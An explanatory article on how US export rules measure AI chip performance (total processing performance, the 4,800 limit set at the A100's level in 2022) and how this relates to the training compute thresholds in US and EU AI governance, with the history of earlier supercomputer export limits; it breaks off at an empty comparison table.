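# Chip performance limits in export rules and the compute thresholds of AI governance

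## What do chip performance limits and training compute thresholds measure?

Governments use chip performance limits and training compute thresholds to determine which AI hardware and AI models fall under special rules. A chip performance limit is a level of chip speed, sometimes combined with other specifications, at or above which a company needs a licence to export the chip. The United States has had such a limit for AI chips, aimed mainly at China, since October 2022. A training compute threshold is a total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which the developer has legal duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the first to take effect was the threshold of 10^26 operations in a US executive order of October 2023,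 which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25.

Chip performance limits and training compute thresholds both count arithmetic operations, and people often confuse them. Export rules limit a chip's theoretical peak rate, in operations per second, while AI laws set thresholds for the total number of operations used to train a model. An exporter can read the peak rate off the maker's data sheet before selling the chip, and it stays the same however the buyer uses the chip. The training total builds up over a run that may last months and occupy thousands of chips, so the developer can estimate it in advance but knows the exact figure only when the run ends. Pistillo and colleagues compare the speed of a chip to the speed of a car, and training compute to the distance the car has covered. The peak rate on the data sheet is then the car's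 top speed.

### The units

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a model takes an enormous number of operations because it repeatedly runs data through the model and slightly adjusts the parameters, the numeric values that determine the model's output. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which work on numbers that a computer stores as a whole number and an exponent (12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^-3). Integer operations work only on whole numbers. The US executive order counted both kinds, while the EU law mentions only floating-point operations.

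The abbreviations are easy to confuse. FLOP refers to a number of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Chipmakers usually write the speed as "FLOPS", with the S standing for "second". Nvidia lists 312 TFLOPS, or 312 trillion floating-point operations per second, for its A100, the data-centre chip around which the US built its 2022 limit. TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second and is not limited to floating-point operations.

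The 312 trillion figure is for a bit length of 16, meaning the chip uses 16 binary digits for each number that goes into the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second, so a limit on operations per second would mean little without a stated bit length.

US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak TOPS times the bit length of the operation. The full definition is in ECCN 3A090, the US control list's entry for advanced computing chips. The February 2025 text appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and runs export controls. It gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS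 means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula includes a 2 to match the way TOPS or FLOPS are counted on a data sheet.

For the A100 the multiplication goes like this:

| Number format | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | Rate × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
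| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |

If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the products, so the A100's TPP is 4,992. The limit in the 2025 text is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Exporters must use the theoretical maximum rate, which BIS assumes is the highest the manufacturer claims. They must also use the rate for dense matrices, grids of numbers in which the chip processes every entry. Nvidia's data sheet also lists doubled rates for sparse matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros. The TPP calculation excludes these rates, which would put the A100 near 10,000.

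Developers train large models on clusters of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. In practice, this usually means thousands of chips in a large data centre. A cluster's performance depends partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which each chip exchanges data with others, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance that a training run achieves.

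### Why operations can stand in for ability

The case for regulating by compute rests on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how far its predictions miss. More compute, spent on larger models and more data, has lowered loss, and models with lower loss have tended to perform better on practical tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain of correlations: compute with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose. Some abilities appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, performance on a few tasks got worse with scale, and risk depends heavily on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability over time. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a very crude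 proxy for risk, and want regulators to use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

A chip limit is even more indirect than a training compute threshold, because a chip's speed affects a model only through the total computation that many such chips perform together. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that developers train advanced AI models on advanced chips, and that those models can help improve weapons and surveillance systems. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the 2022 controls were based on the assumption that AI capability came from raw processing power and the ability to network large numbers of chips.

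Compute is also practical to regulate. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. Sastry and colleagues point out that a small number of companies dominate several key steps in making chips. Large training runs are also easy to notice, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and they are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor. These figures exclude staff and every experiment before the final run. A threshold at either level therefore spares most universities and small firms, at least until compute gets cheaper.

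Lennart Heim is an author of all three academic works cited so far, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Heim and Koessler set out to answer the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether training compute tracks risk well enough to be a basis for regulation and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete.

### How an export licence works

Reaching the chip limit does not by itself forbid a sale. As the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, software and technology. Each entry has a classification number (ECCN), a technical description and a reason for control, which for advanced chips is mainly "regional stability". The entry and the destination together determine whether the exporter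 needs a licence. If so, the exporter applies to BIS, which examines the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application, and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.

Licensing decisions depend heavily on the review standard officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. In its 2023 rule, BIS applied this standard to chips bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval to most other destinations that needed a licence. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each transaction with no presumption either way. This is "not an automatic approval", as a US official said of space-launch exports in Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier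 to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025). The standard also affects whether companies apply at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips for China to conditional case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

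### From a chip's speed to a training total

Speed multiplied by time gives distance, and the same holds here. For one chip:

total operations = (TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the chip's rate in trillions of operations per second, and multiplying by 10^12 converts this to operations per second. The rate for a cluster of identical chips is the rate for one chip times the number of chips.

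Dividing the A100's TPP of 4,992 by 16 bits gives a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. If a training run achieves an assumed 40% of that peak, each chip performs about 125 trillion operations per second, or about 3.9 × 10^21 in a year of roughly 31.5 million seconds. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 operations would then take about 2,500 chip-years, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 about 25,000. A developer with 10,000 A100s would pass the first in around three months and the second in about two and a half years.

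Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100 running at its full 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Running it for 52 weeks at 40% of that rate gives 3.9 × 10^21 operations, the same as the earlier result.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and on the chip. 10^25 operations take about 3,400 chip-years at 30% utilisation and about 2,000 at 50%. A chip with a TPP of 2,400, half the limit, needs about 5,300 chip-years for the same 10^25. A buyer restricted to such chips can still complete the run by using about twice as many chips as a buyer of A100s, or by waiting about twice as long. The chip limit therefore makes a large run slower and more expensive but does not cap its total compute.

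There is less agreement about which operations to count in that total than the formula suggests. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU law also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model). That reason holds only if the later stages continue to use little compute. They also say that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

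The formula also leaves out most of what makes a chip fast in practice, including memory. A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached it from memory. Nvidia sold the A100 in four versions with the same peak arithmetic rates and therefore the same TPP, but their memory bandwidth ranges from 1,555 to 2,039 GB/s and their capacity is either 40 or 80 GB. On work that moves a lot of data for each calculation, a version with faster memory should finish sooner, despite having the same TPP. BIS has since added memory to one of its tests. To qualify for case-by-case review under the 2026 rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

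Networking is also missing. When a developer splits a model across many chips, each chip regularly waits for results from the others and performs no operations while it waits. This is why Nvidia (2020) advertised the A100's direct chip-to-chip link of 600 GB/s, almost ten times the speed of the standard connection inside a server. The 2022 export limit included an interconnect speed alongside processing power, but the processor limits in the 2025 text do not. The conversion formula can account for slow memory and slow links only through lower utilisation, which describes their effect reasonably well but doesn't help predict it from a data sheet.

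The two kinds of rule treat lower-precision arithmetic differently. If a chip halves the bit length and doubles its rate, its TPP is unchanged, but a training threshold counts every operation once, whatever its bit length. Suppose a developer could train at the A100's 8-bit rate with the same 40% utilisation. Each chip would perform about 7.9 × 10^21 operations a year, and the run would reach 10^25 after roughly 1,270 chip-years instead of 2,500, on the same hardware and with no reason to expect a model twice as good. On the A100 those 8-bit operations are integer operations, so they would have counted under the American executive order but, on a literal reading, would not count towards the EU's threshold.

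## How did governments limit exports of fast computers before AI chips?

The United States and its allies began to coordinate export controls against the Eastern Bloc in 1949, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). For decades they had little need for a speed limit on computers, because almost any computer sold to a communist country required official approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, reports that this changed in the 1980s, when manufacturers worldwide were making personal computers by the million and no government could keep track of them. The Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first of these, machines such as the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985. Officials then had to decide how to distinguish supercomputers from ordinary computers.

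At first, governments listed the controlled computers by name. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled about ten of the fastest computers and extended the controls to new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops). They never published the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. A 1988 law required a published definition. The Commerce Department proposed 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1 supercomputer, so the Cray-1 served as a reference product more than three decades before the A100 did. The proposal never took effect in that form. In 1991 the two countries stopped listing computers by name and agreed on a limit of 195 in a new unit.

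### Composite Theoretical Performance

CoCom had adopted the new measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in June 1990. CTP is expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and, unlike Mflops, covers integer and logical operations as well as floating-point ones. The full method for calculating CTP appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced CTP.

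The exporter first works out the fastest rate, R, of each processing unit in the computer, and then adjusts it for the number of bits in each operand, or word length (WL):

theoretical performance (TP) = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit operation counts as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter then adds up the units, from fastest to slowest, with a discount on every unit after the first:

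CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + ... + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coefficient C is 0.75 for units that share memory, so four 1,000-MTOPS processors with a shared memory have a combined rating of 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS. For units that only exchange data over links, C starts at 0.75 and falls in steps to 0.30 beyond the 256th unit, and slow links can reduce it further. The discount roughly accounts for the time processors lose waiting for one another, while TPP includes no such allowance.

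### How the limit moved

CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 member states by 2023. Members agree on common control lists and then write them into their own rules. The table gives the main US limits for countries such as China and Russia. The last two limits are in weighted teraflops (WT), the unit that replaced MTOPS in 2006.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS (extra security safeguards above this level) |
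| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| March 2023 | 70 WT, up from 29 |

Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months, but it often lagged behind the market. Under the 195 MTOPS limit, the rules began to treat makers of desktop workstations as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and argued for a better way to index them.

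The 1996 revision sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to the first, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence at any speed. Exports to the second, mostly countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. The limits in the table apply to the third tier, whose 50 countries included China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales to the fourth, which included Iran and Libya, were essentially prohibited.

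### Were the machines really uncontrollable?

The 1996 limits drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, in which Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit makes sense only if some important military problems require fast computers, some country of concern has the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that let governments control them. They derived a range for the limit from these conditions. The floor is the speed of the best computer that countries of concern can build or obtain despite the controls. The ceiling is the computing power needed by the least demanding military applications above that floor.

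They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. One group of military research applications began at about 7,000, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. This left room for a limit, but they expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, above the level where the first group began, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The computing that a given problem needs stays the same or falls as software improves, while the best freely available computer keeps getting faster. Freely available computers therefore eventually exceed the needs of each existing application, and the case for control then depends on new and more demanding ones. They recommended a review at least once a year.

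The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Stanford study in *Export Controls* (1998) for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The researchers had assumed, for example, that control became impractical about two years after a computer went on sale, because the original seller might no longer know where it was. They also said the cost of stopping leaks had become intolerable, but never estimated it. Their assignment included assessing what countries of concern could do with the computers, but they had not done so. The principal author told GAO that the government lacked the data. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study had judged all computers below 4,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

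GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones, and machines built in Russia, China and India appeared to have limited capability. GAO concluded that countries in the third tier could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

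This weakens the Stanford argument less than it might seem to, because Goodman and colleagues were worried mainly about American machines, which manufacturers sold in large numbers through dealers and buyers could resell or upgrade. A shortage of foreign sellers doesn't show that such machines stay where the exporter sent them. But GAO was right that the evidence for leakage was weak, and the government acted on it anyway. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was military. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

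### Clusters of ordinary machines

Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) gave a stronger reason to doubt the controls, because a buyer could link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, and run them as one large machine. It reported that such clusters, built from readily available parts, had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. One Indian facility that advertised clustered systems was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes. However, officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand.

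The Clinton administration had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because industry expected an eight-processor computer of about 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and officials wanted the limit just above it. Its report to Congress mentioned clusters but not how fast they had become, and covered only 22 of the 172 military applications known to run on computers up to the new limit. GAO thought that controlling individual machines was ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure that depended too much on a processor's clock rate. It called for a panel of experts to look for alternatives, rather than for the government simply to raise the limit to 70,000.

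The next increases followed the same pattern. According to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, the Bush administration justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and this time it also cited clustering. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again asked for a more thorough analysis.

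### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace CTP for computers with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted it in April 2006. The calculation is much shorter:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + ... + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is now a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A vector supercomputer therefore reached the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and one without vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. BIS wanted this difference because it considered specially ordered vector machines more important for national security than computers assembled from mass-market processors, and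 CTP did not separate the two well.

Under the new formula, exporters do not add up processors that communicate only over a local network, which excludes many clusters. BIS set the limit partly in recognition that Chinese clusters of ordinary machines were already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. It converted some minor limits from the old measure by using a reference product. One of these limits was 6 MTOPS, roughly the level of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, so BIS calculated the 386's APP and rounded it up to 0.00001 WT.

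The change that mattered most for AI was the exclusion of short numbers. By 2006 even cheap processors had extra circuits for fast short-number arithmetic, used for sound and video. BIS found that counting these operations overstated a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. That was a reasonable correction for a rule concerned with scientific and weapons simulation, for which 64-bit arithmetic was the better guide. Developers of AI, however, train their models largely on shorter numbers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses 16-bit operations to compare estimates of China's AI computing capacity. The three export measures value an operation as follows, relative to a 64-bit one:

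| Length of the numbers | CTP (1990) | APP (2006) | TPP (today's chip limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

APP counts only the A100's 19.5 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, not its 312 trillion at 16 bits. The chip scores 5.85 WT with the ordinary weight of 0.3 and 17.55 WT with the vector weight. Before the 2023 increase, the limit was 29 WT for whole computers and for assemblies of processors. With the ordinary weight, a computer with five A100s would have scored 29.25 WT, just over the limit, but only because of 64-bit arithmetic that AI training mostly doesn't use. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, so a buyer could have combined any number of such AI chips, however fast, without approaching the limit.

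CTP would at least have reflected the difference, rating the A100's 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as high as its 64-bit arithmetic. Whether the chip would have exceeded the MTOPS limit depends on how far governments would have raised it by then.

Wassenaar members agreed to raise the APP limit in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again in December 2015, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. The aim was to keep a relative lead. The United States restricted exports of the fastest machines and released slower ones once they had become common, so other countries could advance as long as they stayed behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that the limit rose from 29 to 70 WT because large commercial servers, in demand for banking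 and genetic research among other things, were about to exceed the old limit. The members wanted enough margin for "a few years' growth" before the next adjustment. The increase took effect on 14 March 2023, five months after the United States had abandoned the relative lead as its goal for AI chips.

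## Why was the 2022 limit set at the A100's level and applied to future chips?

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 or its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both reached "thresholds that are roughly equivalent to the A100", any system containing such a chip, and the technology to develop or support one. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would reach military users in the two countries.

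The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposes such requirements through "is informed" letters, which bind one company without a public rule. The best public evidence of this letter's wording is therefore Nvidia's summary, and "roughly equivalent to the A100" may be Nvidia's phrase rather than the government's. The word "thresholds" suggests that the letter already contained figures, which Nvidia left out. If so, BIS had settled on numbers by August, then published them in the October rule and applied them to everyone.

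AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in these chips, received a similar letter. US officials told it to stop exporting its top AI chip, the MI250, to China, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022), but AMD believed that its MI100 was unaffected. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* reports that the MI250X was also restricted. AMD's belief about the MI100 suggests that its letter, too, set a performance limit, somewhere between the MI100 and the MI250.

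The letters took effect immediately and affected more than sales. Nvidia warned that it might be unable to finish developing the H100 on time and might have to move some operations out of China. One day after the disclosure, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that the government had authorised the exports Nvidia needed to develop the H100. The government also allowed Nvidia to support American customers' A100s until March 2023 and to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

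Fortune (2022) reported that up to $400 million in sales was at risk. In the filing, made less than a week after the letter, Nvidia said it might lose these sales if the government refused licences or if Chinese customers did not want its "alternative product offerings", which the letter did not cover.

### From two letters to a public rule

A letter binds only the companies that receive it, so for eight weeks, until 21 October 2022, whether an A100 needed a licence could depend on who was shipping it. Thea Kendler, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, took questions from industry about the new rule on 13 October. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) records one questioner pointing out that the companies that build computers from Nvidia and AMD chips had received no letters. Kendler declined to comment on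 whether BIS had sent any, but she confirmed that under the new rule such companies could ship the affected computers to China without a licence until 21 October.

BIS had released the rule on 7 October. It added a new entry, ECCN 3A090, to the Commerce Control List, and a companion entry for computers that contain the chips. In the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set two conditions, and a chip had to meet both before an exporter needed a licence for China:

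- The chip has, or is programmable to have, a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s to and from other chips, not counting volatile memory (the working memory that holds a chip's data while the power is on).
- The chip's processing speed in TOPS, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, is at least 4,800.

BIS later named the second quantity total processing performance (TPP). The entry names no product, but the A100 fits it closely. Its TPP of 4,992 exceeds the processing limit of 4,800 by 4%, and its direct link to other chips runs at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS's example of a chip that reaches 4,800 performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, which are the A100's 312 and 624 trillion rounded down slightly. After the August letter, it is hard to believe that this is a coincidence, but it is still an inference, because neither BIS's stated reasons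 nor Kendler's briefing explains why the limit is 4,800.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it set the limits before taking comments, which it accepted until 12 December. It asked whether "a broader or different scope" would be better. It expected the new chip and computer requirements to produce 1,600 more licence applications a year, and told exporters it would review most of them under a presumption of denial.

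### How the original entry counted operations

A limit this close to one product depends on how exporters do the arithmetic, and BIS settled most of that in technical notes.

The notes already contained the TPP rules described earlier, including the use of the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and they treated the transfer rate the same way. An exporter can therefore classify a chip without testing it, and cannot argue that customers never reach the advertised speed. Because only the highest product of speed and bit length counts, a chip that falls below the limit at one bit length can still reach it at another. For example, a chip that performs 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,200 trillion at 4 bits has products of 2,400 and 4,800, so it meets the processing condition at 4 bits.

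The rule about dense matrices favours the manufacturer. In its annual report, Nvidia (2022) advertised the H100 as having "four petaflops of AI power", or 4,000 trillion operations per second, and described it as an order of magnitude beyond the A100. That figure is for 8-bit arithmetic on sparse matrices. On dense matrices the H100 runs at about half that speed, so its score is roughly 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, which is well above the limit but only about three times the A100's 4,992. Much of the advertised tenfold gain came from using shorter numbers and skipping zeros, neither of which raises a chip's score.

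BIS also wanted the entry to cover chips that work differently from the A100. Conventional processors execute instructions, which an exporter can count, but other designs use what BIS calls "primitive computational units", a category that includes artificial neurons and circuits that calculate with light. For these, the exporter counts 2N − 1 operations each time the unit produces an output from N inputs, so a unit with eight inputs performs 15 operations per output. Any adjustable weight inside the unit counts as an input. Analogue units have no bit length, so the exporter multiplies their speed by 8, as if they worked on 8-bit numbers. If a chip combines several types of unit, the exporter adds up the results. A chip with conventional processors scoring 3,000 and separate computational units scoring 2,000 would score 5,000, which is over the limit.

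BIS defined bit length less carefully, as the length of the longest input or output of an operation. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but usually adds up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading could give it a score of 312 × 32 = 9,984 and also put much slower chips over the limit. BIS's example of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits suggests that the lower score, 312 × 16 = 4,992, is the right one.

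Without the exception for memory, the transfer condition would exclude very few chips. An A100 exchanges between 1,555 and 2,039 GB/s with its own memory, depending on the version, so it and any other chip with fast memory would exceed 600 GB/s even without a link to another processor. All other connections count toward the limit. On a literal reading, the A100's ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds about 60 GB/s to the 600 GB/s from its links to other processors, so the A100 exceeds the limit by about a tenth.

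### Why officials used a level and not a list of names

BIS has not publicly explained the wording of the August letter, so some of the reasons given here are inferences. The simplest reason is that a company can easily rename a product. To cover Nvidia's existing range, the government had to list the A100, the A100X, the H100, Nvidia's DGX computers and any other system containing an A100 or H100. If the letter had stopped there, Nvidia could have given an A100 a new model number, or switched off a few of its processing units, and sold it as a different product. A performance limit covers the renamed chip, and also the altered one if it is still fast enough.

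Later generations of chips raise the same problem over a longer period. The H100 was not yet out when the letter named it, and the chips after it had no names that officials could list. With a list, BIS would have needed a new letter for every generation, and Nvidia could have sold each new chip in China until the letter came. This explanation is also an inference, though it fits the policy that officials announced in the following weeks. A published level helps manufacturers work out years ahead which designs they will be able to sell in China, but it also lets them design chips that fall slightly below it.

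The evidence about other manufacturers is firmer. BIS wrote to at least two companies in August, and by October it had a rule covering graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, reprogrammable chips and custom circuits from any company. Kendler said the controls were based on a chip's technical parameters. She did not say so, but this implies that a start-up or foreign competitor could not simply take over the sales that Nvidia and AMD had lost.

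The limit applied to foreign competitors through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad. For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security set three conditions. The chip must reach the levels in 3A090. It must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory that is itself such a product or has a major part that is. And the exporter must know that the chip, or something containing it, is going to China. A chip that meets all three needs an American licence even if no American company designed, made or sold it.

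When BIS extended a related rule to 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres and AI companies, it explained why it was controlling goods made abroad. Many supercomputer parts that rely on American technology are made outside the United States, so controls on exports from American soil would do little to stop them. BIS also covered chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to send the production technology for such a chip out of China if it had used specified American software to develop the design. BIS justified this requirement by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese organisations had supported China's military modernisation.

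A list of names would have worked badly for either group. When a factory in Taiwan receives a design from a customer, the chip may have no public name, but the factory can calculate its speed from the design. BIS did not make this argument, but the foreign direct product rule depends on some test of this kind.

Manufacturers also could not avoid the limit through a different classification. Some chips appear elsewhere on the control list, for instance because they perform encryption, but Kendler told exporters that any listed item reaching the levels in 3A090 needed the same licence, whatever its category.

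Other governments can also copy a numeric limit such as "600 GB/s and 4,800" into their own control lists, which they couldn't do with a private letter to Nvidia. BIS imposed the limit unilaterally, but it promised to replace it if an international export control regime adopted its own, and Kendler said that BIS would seek multilateral controls on the new entries.

### A rule about AI with no definition of AI

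Kendler was asked how BIS had defined artificial intelligence. She answered that the controls were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence" and depended only on the chip's technical parameters.

AI was central to the official case for the rule. The rule's introduction describes China using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems and carry out mass surveillance, and Kendler added disinformation campaigns. But the introduction gives just as much space to older concerns, such as nuclear weapons design and hypersonic missiles. These involve heavy computation whether or not it is called AI, so a chip limit covers them as well.

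A performance limit also saves officials from having to judge what a buyer plans to do. In the 1990s, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian computer buyer was military, with poor results. BIS described a similar problem in the October rule when explaining its new limits on American support for Chinese chipmaking. It said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between military and civilian research, makes it harder to tell which items are meant for restricted uses. The August letter still gave military use as its reason, but the October rule made the licence requirement depend on the chip and the country, regardless of the buyer.

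The drawback is that the limit treats very different uses alike. A Chinese hospital that wants A100s for medical research needs a licence, just as an AI laboratory does. Yet the laboratory can train a model on thousands of slower chips without a licence. Officials can consider the buyer only when someone applies for a licence, and most buyers have little reason to expect approval because of the presumption of denial.

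### Why the level was the A100's, and why it stayed there

The clearest official statement of the policy came between the letters and the rule, in a speech by National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan at a technology summit in Washington on 16 September 2022. Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" approach in which it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said this approach no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

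Sullivan did not mention the A100, the letters or any limit on chip speed. Four weeks later, Kendler quoted the new aim and said the October measures were meant to achieve it. A larger lead is therefore an officially stated aim of the rule as a whole.

The aim of keeping the largest possible lead over China explains why the limit did not rise automatically. Under the old approach, governments raised their limits on computers every few years as fast machines became common, so buyers in China got faster computers but stayed behind. Given that aim, the release of a faster American chip is no reason to let China buy the previous one.

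The most likely explanation for the 4,800 limit is that it was a compromise between keeping the largest possible lead and protecting trade, though no official has said so. A government that wanted only the largest lead would have restricted slower chips too. But Kendler said BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to have "the least possible impact on commercial activity", and that they applied only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today". Although the A100 had been on the market for two years by then, it was still a standard chip for AI data centres, and the only Nvidia chip that the letter placed clearly above it was the unreleased H100. A limit just below the A100 covered these two and AMD's best chips and left most of the market unrestricted.

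A fixed limit chosen as a compromise in 2022 becomes stricter as chips improve. The table compares it with a sliding limit that keeps Chinese buyers two generations behind, on the assumption that every generation raises the top score by a factor of 3.2, as the H100 did over the A100. Each figure is the speed of the best American chip divided by the speed of the best chip that buyers in China can get without a licence.

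| Best American chip | Its score | Lead with the limit fixed at 4,800 | Lead with a two-generation sliding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
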